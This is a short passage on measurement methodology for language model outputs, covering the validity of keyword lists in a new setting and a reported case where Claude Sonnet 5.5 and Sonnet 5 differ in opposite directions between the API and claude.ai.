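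That check supports using the list in that community, but the share would probably be lower for a modern chat model. Misogyny is rarer in its outputs, and a listed word may appear because the model is explaining or rejecting it. For a new model, people should read random samples of both the matches and the remaining outputs.

The difference between two models can also change direction from one setting to another. Anthropic measures how often its models acknowledge other points of view, a feature of style with no obvious connection to toxicity. Through the API, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this less often than Sonnet 5 (41.4% compared with 45.7%). On claude.ai, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness, it did so more often (60.2% compared with 52.9%). Someone who read outputs from only one setting could have described a real change there but predicted the wrong direction for the other, so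 the fresh outputs should come from every setting the claim is meant to cover.
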